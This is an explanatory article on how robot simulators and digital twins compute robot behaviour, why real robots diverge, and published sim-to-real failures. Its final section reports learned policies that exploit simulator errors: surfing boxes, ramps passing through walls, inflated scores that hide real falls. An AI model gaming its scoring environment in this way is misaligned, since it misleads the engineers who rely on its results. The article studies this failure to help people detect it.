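# Simulation, digital twins and the sim-to-real gap in validating robot behavior

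## What does a robot simulation compute, and why does the real robot behave differently?

A robot simulation is a program that calculates how a modelled robot moves, what it touches and what its sensors register while a control program drives it. Engineers use simulations to compare designs and tune controllers. They also use them to check a new controller for safety before running it on the hardware, as Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues note in *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023).

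Many robots now run a learned policy, a neural network that takes in sensor readings, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs the next movement command. Training sets the network's internal numbers, using recorded demonstrations or trial and error. Nobody can reliably predict from those numbers what the network will do with an object that was not in its training data, so engineers have to run it and watch. Doing this on a physical robot is slow and sometimes dangerous, whereas a simulator can run thousands of robots at once. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits large-scale simulation for sturdy walking robots and for drones that beat human champions at racing.

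Those are successes of training. Whether a simulated trial also measures what the physical robot will do depends on what the simulator leaves out.

### One control step

Take an arm with a two-finger gripper that has to lift an empty plastic food container weighing 60 grams. The simulation runs as a loop. If the policy decides twenty times a second and the physics advances in steps of one millisecond, each decision covers fifty physics steps. (These figures, and the others for the container below, are illustrations.)

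The policy reads a simulated camera image and the simulated joint angles, and outputs a target angle for each joint and a command to close the fingers. An actuator model turns these into forces and torques. MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, usually does this with a linear formula, which the *Computation* chapter of its manual gives as a constant times the command, plus terms proportional to the joint's position and speed. Aljalbout and colleagues list complications in physical motors, including lag, play between gear teeth (backlash) and dead zones in which a small command produces no motion. Firmware between the policy and the motor also filters and limits commands, often in ways the manufacturer does not disclose, and the power electronics add a delay of hundreds of microseconds. The fingers close before the arm rises in simulation, but on the real robot they may still be closing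 as it rises, which tips over a container this light.

Next the physics simulator works out the motion. At each step MuJoCo solves

M a + c = τ + Jᵀf

where M holds the masses and inertias of the arm and the container, a is the acceleration to find, c collects gravity and the forces that arise from the motion itself, τ is the torque from the motors and other applied forces, and f is the contact force, which Jᵀ converts into its effect on the joints. The software multiplies the acceleration by the step length to update the velocity, and the new velocity by the step length to update the position. Most of this is routine. The contact force is the hard part.

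Friction determines whether the gripper can lift the container. If each finger presses with a force N, friction at the two pads can support at most 2μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. The container weighs about 0.59 newtons, so with μ at 0.5, each finger must press with at least 0.59 newtons. If the real container is greasy and μ is 0.25, the minimum doubles to 1.18 newtons. A policy that presses with 0.8 newtons would then lift the container every time in simulation but drop it on the real robot. Squeezing much harder can buckle the real container's wall, which most simulators don't reproduce because they treat bodies as perfectly rigid.

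Even with the right friction coefficient, the contact calculation introduces errors. Le Lidec and colleagues set out three laws for rigid contact. Surfaces can push but never pull, and push only while they touch. Friction is at most μ times the pressing force. When surfaces slide, friction acts directly against the sliding. Satisfying all three laws together is difficult in general, so simulators relax one or another for speed. Some replace the round cone of permitted friction forces with a four-sided pyramid, which biases friction towards the corners. In the researchers' test, this made a simulated cube launched straight ahead drift sideways. MuJoCo and Drake, another robotics simulator, use a convex model (one that standard optimization methods can solve reliably), which lets a sliding object float slightly above the surface, at a height equal to the step length times μ times the sliding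 speed. For the container, sliding at 10 centimetres a second, that is 0.05 millimetres, too little to affect a lift.

Specialists disagree about how much harm soft contact models do. MuJoCo's developers argue that all real materials give a little, so a slightly soft contact model is more accurate than a perfectly hard one. Le Lidec and colleagues answer that the softness in MuJoCo comes from a numerical convenience and has no physical basis. Both points hold for a plastic container between rubber pads. The container is soft, but a simulator gets its softness right only if someone has measured the stiffness and entered it. Gripped objects also slip slowly in MuJoCo, which its modelling guide describes as a property of the contact model "by design". A simulated container can therefore creep out of a grip that would hold it in reality, which counts against the policy. The guide offers settings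 that reduce or stop the creep.

Simplified shapes cause a cruder error. MuJoCo calculates collisions using the convex hull of an object's surface mesh, the shape shrink-wrap would take around it, but still draws the original mesh. An open container therefore looks open to the simulated camera but is closed in the physics, so a finger cannot reach inside the rim until the user builds the container out of several convex pieces.

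Finally, the renderer draws what the camera would see from the new positions, and that image goes back to the policy. Fast renderers use an ideal pinhole camera and leave out lens flare and rolling-shutter distortion. Simulated depth cameras commonly omit interference from ambient light. Many simulators draw sensor noise from the same bell curve everywhere, though real noise varies with the surface, the temperature and the motion. Under a workshop lamp, the real container has a bright streak down one side and perhaps a hole in its depth image at the rim, so the policy aims a centimetre off and the next command starts from that error.

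Contact also magnifies small differences. According to MuJoCo's manual, even a tiny numerical difference between two states becomes significant as the simulation runs, and real-world physics behaves the same way. A simulated lift and a real lift that appear to start from the same position can therefore end differently even with an excellent model, so a fair comparison needs many of each.

### Where the errors come from, and which ones matter

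Aljalbout and colleagues group the causes into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. The container's friction, weight and flexible wall belong to dynamics, the streak of light to perception, and the fingers' delay to actuation. System design covers causes in the system around the robot, such as late or lost messages, a safety function that stops the arm at a virtual wall, or control code that runs at a different rate than in simulation. The survey also places wear, heat and people under dynamics. Simulators usually reduce people to figures with predefined movements.

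The survey defines the "reality gap" as the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and the "performance gap" as the difference in how well a given policy does in the two, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the average score of the policy π. The performance gap is the sim-to-real gap that matters for testing, and it depends on the policy as well as on the simulator. A policy that always grips firmly may do equally well in both environments even if the simulated friction is badly wrong, as long as the container can take the grip. This is why developers often vary the simulator's parameters at random during training (domain randomization). A small performance gap can also be misleading. If the policy fails in 20 of 100 simulated lifts because the container slips, and in 20 of 100 real lifts because of poor aim, the performance gap is zero even though the simulation produces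 the wrong kind of failure.

A more detailed simulation is not automatically a better test. *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post on the history of simulation-based control, describes a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate vehicle model did as well as a more accurate one. It also notes that two systems that behave almost identically can perform quite differently once a controller acts on them. A model has to be accurate in the respects that matter to the task, and engineers usually cannot tell in advance which those are. An error of 20 grams in the container's mass hardly changes how the arm moves, but it changes the minimum grip force by a third.

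Measuring the parameters of an expensive robot is of limited help because its built-in controllers are always on. Suppose the next state of the arm is Ax + Bu, where x is the present state and u is the motor command, and the built-in controller sets u = Kx. The data then determine only the sum A + BK. Adding any error E to B and subtracting EK from A leaves this sum unchanged, so many different models of the arm fit the same recordings equally well. Engineers can narrow the choice if they can add their own test signals to the controller's commands, but otherwise they are partly guessing.

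### Simulation and digital twin

A digital twin represents one particular arm or work cell, whereas the model described so far could represent any arm of that type and any container of that shape. Measurements keep the twin matched to the original. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) requires a twin to be "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", to be able to predict, and to inform decisions, with information passing in both directions. ISO's *Automation systems and integration*, the international framework for digital twins in manufacturing, is also based on constant updating, and it allows a twin to represent personnel and materials. Under either description, a scene that someone scanned once and never measured again is a simulation rather than a digital twin.

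Updating a digital twin corrects the numbers in its model but doesn't change the equations. Even if the cell's twin receives a new friction coefficient every morning, it still models the container as rigid.

### Training, validation and verification

A simulator that is useful for training can still be inadequate for testing. Its errors do limited harm in training as long as someone tries the finished policy on the robot, a step the survey includes in its procedure for moving a policy from simulation to hardware. When the simulation is the test, its result is the evidence, so an error in the simulator carries over into the conclusion. Using the same simulator for both is even riskier, because a policy that has adapted to the invisible lid on the container will be tested with the same lid in place.

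Engineers need to check a simulator in two ways before relying on a simulated test. One is verification, which checks that the software solves its own equations correctly and needs no robot. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated dragging a cube across a plane with a time step of a hundredth of a millisecond, then repeated the run with longer steps to see how much the result changed. The convex contact model was the most sensitive to the longer steps. They also stacked a 1,000-kilogram cube on a one-gram cube, and the solvers that handle contacts one at a time failed to converge and produced unrealistic motion. A heavy arm pressing on a 60-gram container is a milder case of the same mass imbalance.

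Validation means checking that a simulator's equations, with the parameter values chosen for them, match the world. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts (2021)* does this for impacts, comparing the contact models of three simulators with physical experiments. In *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain that all practical contact models imitate the effects of contact, because calculating how microscopic surface bumps deform and interlock is infeasible at the scale of a robot. A simulator can therefore solve its friction law very precisely and still be wrong about grease on polypropylene. Validation for one use also does not necessarily carry over to another, so good agreement on hard impacts is only weak evidence that a simulator will be accurate when a robot squeezes a thin wall.

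*CLASH (2026)*, a paper on correcting simulated collisions with real data, lists misdirected friction and bodies that sink into each other among the drawbacks of fast contact models, but still states that modern simulators generally give a useful approximation of how objects move after an impact. Whether that approximation is good enough depends on what the simulation is used for.

### Three questions for a simulated test

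Ranking two policies demands the least accuracy from a simulation. If the simulated container is too easy to grip, both policies benefit, and their ranking may still be correct. The error matters more if the policies work differently. Suppose one pinches the wall, which depends on friction, and the other lifts from under the rim, which depends mostly on shape. Excess friction then helps the first policy more, and the simulation can rank the worse policy higher.

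Estimating how often a policy fails is harder than ranking policies, because the simulated rates must match the real ones as well as put the policies in the right order. Suppose three policies succeed in 90, 80 and 70 percent of simulated lifts but in 60, 50 and 40 percent of real ones. The simulation ranks them correctly, but the best policy fails in 40 percent of real lifts instead of the predicted 10 percent. A failure rate also depends on the mix of containers, positions and lighting. If the simulated mix differs from the one in the workplace, the rate is wrong even with perfect physics.

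Of the three questions, whether the robot can injure someone needs the strongest evidence. Success rates don't answer it, because a lift in which the arm's elbow strikes a co-worker still counts as a success if the container ends up in the right place. The tester needs to know the contact force and the part of the body it acts on, and simulators are often less reliable about force than about motion. Le Lidec and colleagues show that when objects touch at several points, different sets of contact forces can produce exactly the same movement. The set a simulator reports depends on its solver and may differ from what a force sensor would measure. In a simpler example from MuJoCo's manual, something pushes against a wall without moving, and the force can't be calculated from the motion unless the model includes how the materials deform. A simulated arm can therefore follow the real arm's recorded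 path exactly and still give the wrong force on a person's hand.

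## What has failed on physical robots after working in simulation?

Most of the well-documented failures started in the motors, although contact is the hardest part of a robot simulation to calculate. These cases come from research groups that trained a policy in simulation, saw it fail on the robot and then changed the simulator or the training until a new policy worked.

### Two walking robots, 2018 and 2019

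Minitaur is a small four-legged robot with eight motors, made by Ghost Robotics. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues trained policies for it by trial and error in PyBullet, a physics simulator. Their first policy walked slowly in simulation, but the real robot fell over immediately when it ran the same policy.

The researchers found two faults in the simulator. PyBullet's built-in motor control chooses whatever torque brings a joint to the required state by the end of the time step, so a simulated motor stays steady even with very aggressive settings. A real controller uses the angle and speed it measured a moment earlier, so it can oscillate with the same settings. They replaced the built-in control with the equations of an ideal electric motor, but the real robot still often sank or couldn't lift its feet, because a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises. They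 then added a curve to the motor model to account for this.

The other fault was that PyBullet applies commands and returns sensor readings with no delay. To measure the delay on the real robot, the researchers sent a brief pulse to a motor and timed how long the movement took to appear in the readings. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the motor controller and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer running the policy.

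With both corrections, Minitaur galloped at 1.34 metres a second in simulation and 1.18 in reality. To check that the corrections explained this close match, Tan and colleagues trained 100 trotting policies in each of three versions of the simulation and ran the three best from each on the robot, three times each. Policies from the original simulator did well in simulation and badly on the robot, even when training had included random pushes. Only the corrected simulator produced policies that did about equally well in both, and omitting either the motor model or the delay made them fail. They also found that policies with twelve sensor readings scored higher in simulation than policies with four, but lower on the robot.

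ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, has a spring in each of its twelve joint drives, which makes the torque harder to predict. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained policies on three motor models and kept the rest of the procedure the same. One model delivered any commanded torque instantly. Another ran the drive's actual control code with measured parameters, and the researchers spent more than a week tuning it by hand. With policies trained on either of these models, the robot couldn't take a single step without falling. Its legs shook violently, probably because the models didn't account properly for delays.

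The third model was a small neural network that predicted torque from a joint's recent position errors and speeds. It needed less than four minutes of recordings from the robot. Policies trained with it made the physical robot walk, and one built for speed reached 1.5 metres a second, compared with 1.58 in simulation. Both the network and the instant-torque model were less accurate when trained policies drove the robot than on validation recordings, although the network was still accurate enough for its policies to work. Its average torque error rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton-metres, while the instant-torque model's rose from 3.55 to 5.74.

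*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) kept a learned motor model for ANYmal. Motors remain a common cause of failure. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) call unmodelled motor limits and delays a primary reason that policies for two-legged robots look stable in simulation and then fail on hardware.

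### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI trained a human-shaped robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports a median of 50 targets per trial across 100 simulated trials and 13 across ten physical trials. The physical trials ranged from 1 to 50 targets.

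This gap remained even though the researchers had varied the simulator's parameters heavily during training. To find out which variations mattered, they trained more policies, each with one group of variations left out. They tested these policies on the same hand and interleaved the trials in case the hand changed during testing.

| Left out of training | Median targets reached on the real hand |
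|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Variation in physical parameters | 2 |
| Added effects such as motor backlash, delays and random forces | 2 |
| All of these | 0 |

With ten trials per policy, the difference between 13 and 8.5 could easily be due to chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the drop to 2.

The researchers found other causes by watching the robot. Sometimes an edge of the object caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, and a policy trained with the wrist joint locked reached a median score of 28.5 on the real robot. Its median in simulation was still 50, the highest score possible, so the researchers could not have predicted from that median that locking the wrist would help.

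A year later OpenAI ran the same policy again, after both the physical setup and the simulator had changed. According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), the simulated median was again 50, but the real median had fallen from 13 to 2. A new policy, trained on the current setup with the old ranges of variation, reached a real median of only 1. The researchers blamed this on not having retuned the simulation by hand to match the new hardware. To fix it, they widened the ranges automatically as the policy improved, and the best policy trained this way reached a real median of 42.

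The same project measured what happens when real images look different from rendered ones. The hand relied on a neural network to estimate a cube's position and orientation from camera images. When the researchers trained this network without varying the lighting, materials and other features of the rendered scene, its orientation error was 4 degrees on rendered images and 129 degrees on real ones. Training with the variation raised the error on rendered images to 6.5 degrees but reduced it to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

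OpenAI's hand worked inside a cage, but others have since used the approach in less controlled surroundings. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a hand that turns a cube in an open laboratory.

### Recent failures

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Lenovo's six-legged robot Saturn Lite with the usual variations in mass, motor strength and damping. It walked well in simulation. The real robot could walk backward but fell when it walked forward, and the researchers had to put it on a tether.

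They first tried the ANYmal remedy, training a motor network on recordings of the backward walking. The robot could then walk forward unsteadily on flat ground but could not climb stairs. Next they drove single joints through a sine wave and fitted a model to the response. Static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it moves, was about nine times that of a comparable joint on the Go1, a widely used four-legged robot. It was 1 percent of the joint's maximum torque, compared with 0.13 percent on the Go1. Removing the waterproof sealing rings reduced static friction by 70 percent.

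That experiment shows where the friction came from, but it doesn't prove that friction caused the falls, because the assembled robot kept its seals. Better evidence is that the robot stopped falling when its policies were trained with static friction. When training used the measured friction from the start, the simulated robot stood still and learned nothing. Training worked when the researchers varied the friction between zero and 1.2 times the measured value, and the robot then walked steadily and managed stairs.

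Hu and colleagues also tried their policies in Webots, a second simulator. This is a common and inexpensive check before testing on hardware, but here it was misleading. In Webots, the policy trained without static friction did best, while the one that later worked on the robot jittered and jumped.

Extreme motions such as flips put very heavy loads on a humanoid's motors. In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to perform flips, handsprings and breakdancing on Unitree's G1 humanoid. Some of the researchers work at Unitree. Before they corrected the policy for the real motors, it completed 95.2 percent of the extreme motions in simulation. On the robot, flips and breakdancing were unstable and acrobatics failed consistently.

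The researchers then added corrections one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. A real motor produces less torque the faster it spins, and limiting the simulated motors in the same way was enough to make flips stable. Breakdancing also needed wider variation during training. Acrobatics still failed, mostly because the knees braked so sharply on hard landings that the motors fed power back into the system and triggered the robot's electrical protection. Penalizing heavy knee braking during training fixed this.

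The corrected policy succeeded in 91 percent of 157 real trials. Its simulated success rate on the extreme motions was 95.6 percent, less than half a point above that of the version that had failed. Most of the remaining failures also occur on hard landings, when a motor draws too much current or the battery voltage drops too far. The robot performs the same motions reliably in simulation.

Another robot failed because the ground was different. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training TOCABI, a humanoid 180 centimetres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms, to walk. They repeated each method from several random starting points. Policies from all three methods walked on the laboratory's uneven, slippery floor. On a gym mat six centimetres thick, every policy trained with ordinary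 domain randomization fell, while every policy trained with the team's own method stayed up. That method disturbs the joint torques in a way that depends on what the robot is doing, and draws a new pattern of disturbance for each simulated episode.

*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a simulator until its joint and motion readings resemble those from the robot. The method did not fix backward walking on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. Digit's policy failed outright at walking backward, so the researchers had no recordings of the robot doing it properly, whereas Lenovo's team could record the direction that worked. The adjusted simulator couldn't reproduce Digit's fall, and policies retrained in it fell the same way.

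Heat causes failures that develop more slowly. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes tests of a policy trained in simulation to lift an object with the SO-101, a low-cost arm. The policy succeeded in every trial with cool motors, in 75 percent with a hot shoulder motor, and in 70 percent when the wrist was hot as well. A correction, also trained in simulation, raised both figures to 85 percent. The gain was only two or three lifts in twenty, which is weak evidence for the correction.

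In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), a four-legged robot carrying three kilograms walked normally for seven minutes, then stopped because a knee motor had overheated. With a second policy, trained with a reward for keeping the motors cool, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes until the battery ran out. The researchers couldn't start both runs at the same motor temperature, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

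### Which failures become public

These cases can't show how often simulation misleads, because nobody has counted the policies that researchers simulated, tried on a robot and dropped without reporting. Nearly all of the cases also end with the problem solved. Researchers proposing a new training method need to show an older one failing, and they have little reason to spend weeks trying to make the older one work. TOCABI might have crossed the mat with ordinary domain randomization that included soft ground.

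Papers usually give less attention to earlier failures than to the final success. *AGILE* (2026), which presents a workflow for training humanoids, reports that all five of its tasks transferred to real robots, though its evidence is demonstrations rather than measurements. It lists motor modelling, contact and overly aggressive motions as the main problems during development, but this doesn't show how many attempts failed because of each problem.

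Published cases are also more likely to involve failures that show up quickly, such as a fall on the first step. A fault that occurs in one trial out of a hundred has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in ten trials. None of the robots described here was working in a warehouse or factory, where rare faults would have time to appear.

None of these cases comes from an accident investigation, a recall or a regulator's file, so they provide no evidence of how often a robot passes simulated tests and then injures someone. An injury report could help establish that only if it recorded what the developer had simulated and what the simulation had predicted.

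### Four kinds of cause

The remedy for a failure depends on its cause. Sometimes the simulator has the right equation but the wrong value for a parameter, and engineers can measure that value or vary it during training. This was largely the problem in OpenAI's re-run, where the parameters had suited an earlier version of the hand. Saturn Lite's failure was similar, because the researchers had in effect assumed that static friction was zero. A measured value goes out of date whenever someone repairs the robot or a part wears.

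Missing physics needs a new equation or a model learned from recordings. No setting would have rescued ANYmal's instant-torque motor, which had no delay to adjust. Similarly, varying the friction or mass won't make a simulated G1 trip its battery protection if the simulation has no battery voltage. (Policies that succeed by relying on a simulator's errors are a related problem.)

TOCABI's fall on the mat looks more like the result of a scenario missing from simulation. The researchers tested the policies in MuJoCo on soft, rough ground with altered feet, and those trained with ordinary domain randomization collapsed within six seconds. A simulator could therefore reproduce the weakness when it included such ground. Because the test changed the softness, the roughness and the feet together, it doesn't show that softness alone caused the collapses.

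A wrong success criterion can hide a problem even when the motion is accurate. The overheating robot walked exactly as its training had rewarded it for doing. In a subtler example from *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), a humanoid with stiffer joint settings completed all the tested motions. In a crouching motion, its average torque was almost the same as with softer settings, but the peak rose from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres and the ankles oscillated. A test that recorded only completion would have passed both versions. Tests can catch such problems by recording what wears out or endangers the robot, but for heat the simulator also needs a thermal model. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes one with 22 parameters that predicts motor temperatures to within about one degree.

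Digit's backward fall doesn't yet fit under any of these headings. The robot's developers couldn't reproduce the fall in simulation or record Digit walking backward successfully, so they can't tell whether they need a better measurement, a new equation or a different test.

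## Why do learned policies exploit errors in the simulator?

Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well in the simulator, whether the score comes from skill or from an error in the simulator. In simulation, the plastic food container described earlier has an invisible lid. A policy might happen to press a fingertip on that lid and drag the container to a spot where it is easier to grip. The attempt scores well, so training makes the movement more likely. On the real robot, the finger drops into the empty container. Behavior that scores well only because it relies on a simulator error is called simulator exploitation, and it requires no intent.

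### The arithmetic of selection

The simulated score of a policy π has two parts:

S(π) = R(π) + e(π)

Here S is the success rate in simulation, R is the success rate on the real robot, and e is the simulator's error, which usually differs from policy to policy. *DreamTrue* (2026), for example, compares a physics simulator's results with the predictions of a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens next and serves as a simulator. On the line fitted to these results, a policy that always failed in the physics simulator would still succeed about 9 percent of the time in the world model, while one that always succeeded would stay at about 100 percent. The errors came mainly from failed grasps that the world model showed as completed.

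Training keeps the policies with the highest S, so it favors a large positive e as well as a high R. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies that each succeed in 60 percent of real trials. The simulator's error for each policy is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest error is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above zero, or about 16 points. The winning policy therefore scores about 76 percent in simulation but still succeeds 60 percent of the time on the robot. This gap grows with the number of candidates, even if the simulator stays the same. The expected winning score is 68 percent with ten candidates and 84 percent with a million.

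In practice, candidates also differ in skill. If their real success rates vary around 60 percent with the same 5-point standard deviation, the candidate that scores highest in simulation succeeds about 83 percent of the time there and about 71 percent on the robot. Training has produced a better policy, but about half of the apparent improvement is error.

These figures only illustrate the direction of the bias, because training doesn't draw policies at random. Successive versions of a policy resemble each other and share many errors, so 1,000 versions count as fewer than 1,000 independent draws. But training also moves step by step towards higher scores. If the error grows as a movement becomes more extreme, training can reach much larger errors than random sampling would.

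Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result, which they call simulation optimization bias. They consider a policy optimized on a limited number of simulated variants of a robot, which differ in mass, friction and other parameters. On any set of variants, the optimized policy scores at least as high as the policy that is truly best overall. This inequality still holds when averaged over all possible sets, so the optimized policy's score is too high on average, even if the errors in the parameters average out to zero. The proof assumes that the real robot's parameters come from the same range as the simulated ones, so it covers wrong parameter values but not physics missing from the simulator, which could make the bias larger.

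### Why a retest in the same simulator misses the error

The extra 16 points come from the way one policy interacts with one simulator, so they return in every batch of rollouts. Ten thousand new rollouts would again give 76 percent, to within about a point. If the extra points came from testing each policy too few times, a fresh batch would bring the score back to 60 percent. New starting positions or unfamiliar objects would help only if they happened to stop the trick from working.

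Checking the simulator against the robot before training doesn't guarantee that they will agree afterwards either. *WoVR+* (2026) compares a world model with a physical robot, using two policies on each of three tasks and 120 rollouts in each setting. Success rates in the two had a correlation of 0.97. But the comparison came before trial-and-error training in the world model, so it didn't include policies selected for scoring well there. Training may favor exactly the policies whose success rates in the world model don't match those on the robot.

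### Early cases

Some of the best-known examples come from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the highest-scoring designs and change them at random. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who used these algorithms.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Some of the swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step, and the resulting errors add up when motion is fast. For a weight on a spring, the simplest Euler method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second and h is the step length. With steps of one millisecond, a weight that swings once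 a second gains about 4 percent in energy each second. At five swings a second, its energy grows 2.7-fold each second. The swimmers could therefore gain energy by twitching fast. Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug in the collision code. When they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw them into the air.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that ran faster by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground during one long step, before the simulator detected contact, and the simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team stopped this by increasing the damping at the ground, raising the minimum robot size and changing how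 the simulator chose its time step.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier, and it achieved nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The software applied so much force that the value for the force became too large to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

Some surprising results come from a flawed scoring rule rather than an error in the simulator. When Sims first rewarded creatures for speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid ones that fell over. Real towers fall over too, so the fault was in how he scored the creatures.

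The cases collected by Lehman and colleagues show that the exploited flaws can be ordinary, such as a coarse time step or a number format, in simulators that worked well for typical motion. The researchers chose these cases from 90 submissions for being striking, so the collection doesn't show how common exploitation is.

### Recent cases in robotics

*Factory* (2022), which presents a simulator for assembly tasks, calls it a common experience that trial-and-error training exposes and exploits any inaccuracy or instability in the simulator. Its developers therefore treat successful training as evidence that their simulator is sound. This works only if someone checks how the policy succeeds, because a policy that exploits an error also gets a high score.

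Learned policies often exploit simulators that let solid bodies pass into each other. *Midas* (2022) compares policies trained in Bullet, a widely used physics simulator, with policies trained in a simulator that prevents such overlap. In many of the Bullet runs that counted as successes, the object visibly cut into its container. The developers of the competing simulator ran the comparison and trained each policy for only 30 rounds, but the overlap is easy to verify.

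*IndustReal* (2023) addresses the same flaw in a task where an arm inserts a peg into a hole. After each simulated attempt, the software measured how far the peg had passed into the solid part of the socket. It discarded attempts with more than one millimetre of overlap and reduced the reward for the others according to depth. Policies trained with both measures succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6 percent of simulated trials, depending on how much overlap a success could include. With one measure or neither, no policy exceeded 40 percent, even when insertions counted regardless of overlap. The uncorrected policies therefore gained little from the overlap, so the experiment is better evidence that false contacts mislead training than that they inflate the final score.

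Simulated motors can also produce forces that no real motor could. PyBullet's built-in motor control, for example, gave the simulated Minitaur whatever torque it needed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo in which the simulated players could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, although a real robot on a box would have nothing to push against. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall.

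World models rely on patterns from their training data, with no equations of motion to constrain them. Dharna and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a player inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The player learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing and even extinguished fireballs as they formed, though moving that way has no such effect in the real game.

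### A learned simulator for ANYmal D

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured how much a world model and a physics simulator can differ in their results for the same policies. Singh audited the Robotic World Model, a published neural network for the four-legged ANYmal D. It predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and joint commands, then includes that prediction in its next input.

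The network's developers had released their code, one trained network and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that it reproduced the original's outputs and training calculations exactly, and trained new copies on the recording. Singh then used the developers' training code to train walking policies inside these copies. The policies did not run in a physics simulator until the test, which used a separate MuJoCo model that Singh had built by hand. The developers' own policy fell in only one of 80 episodes in that model, so it was possible for a policy to pass the test.

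Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 physics episodes, although at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes in their own simulators ended in a fall. Their imagined scores ranged from 3.79 to 5.13. A policy trained in the released network had an imagined score of 2.07 but fell in only 10 percent of physics episodes. Scores from different simulators aren't strictly comparable, but choosing the policy with the highest score would have meant choosing one that fell in every physics episode.

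Much of this comes from the recording, which contains no falls, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no examples to learn from. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall in at most 12 percent of cases. Training had also led the policies to imagined states and commands that were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy.

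Better prediction did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps in MuJoCo, including noisy and random movement, and trained new simulators on them. One predicted the MuJoCo robot's motion more accurately than the released network did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But the developers' policy fell in 39 percent of episodes in this simulator and in none in the released network. Singh attributes part of the trouble with the new simulators to two design mistakes, in how the data was scaled and in training too little. A further experiment avoided both mistakes by briefly retraining the released network on MuJoCo data. All 18 retrained copies predicted better than the original at 1 and 8 steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed.

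Singh writes "We do not know" about why a more accurate simulator would give worse policies. One likely reason is that the accuracy tests follow recorded movements, while training drives the policy away from them. Another is that small errors build up over the 100 steps simulated at a time during training, and only 2 of the 18 copies became more accurate over that many steps. But the error at 100 steps also did not reliably predict which copies would produce walking policies.

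The audit is a preprint by one independent author, and no other group has reproduced it. Singh tested one robot with one gait on flat ground, only in simulation. The policies had little training, and even the better ones in the main comparison fell in 31 to 45 percent of episodes. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a real ANYmal would fall. But the difference between almost no imagined falls and 80 out of 80 in the physics simulator is too large for these limits to explain, especially since the developers' policy walked in the same test.

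### Countermeasures and what they miss

Developers can penalize implausible motion, as IndustReal does when objects overlap, or patch the flaw itself, but both methods work only on errors that someone has thought to look for. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that put every atom at the same point. After the physicists patched their model, the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law. A motion can also pass every consistency check and still be wrong. Singh tried to detect bad predictions by checking whether predicted joint angles matched predicted joint speeds, but the check did no better than chance.

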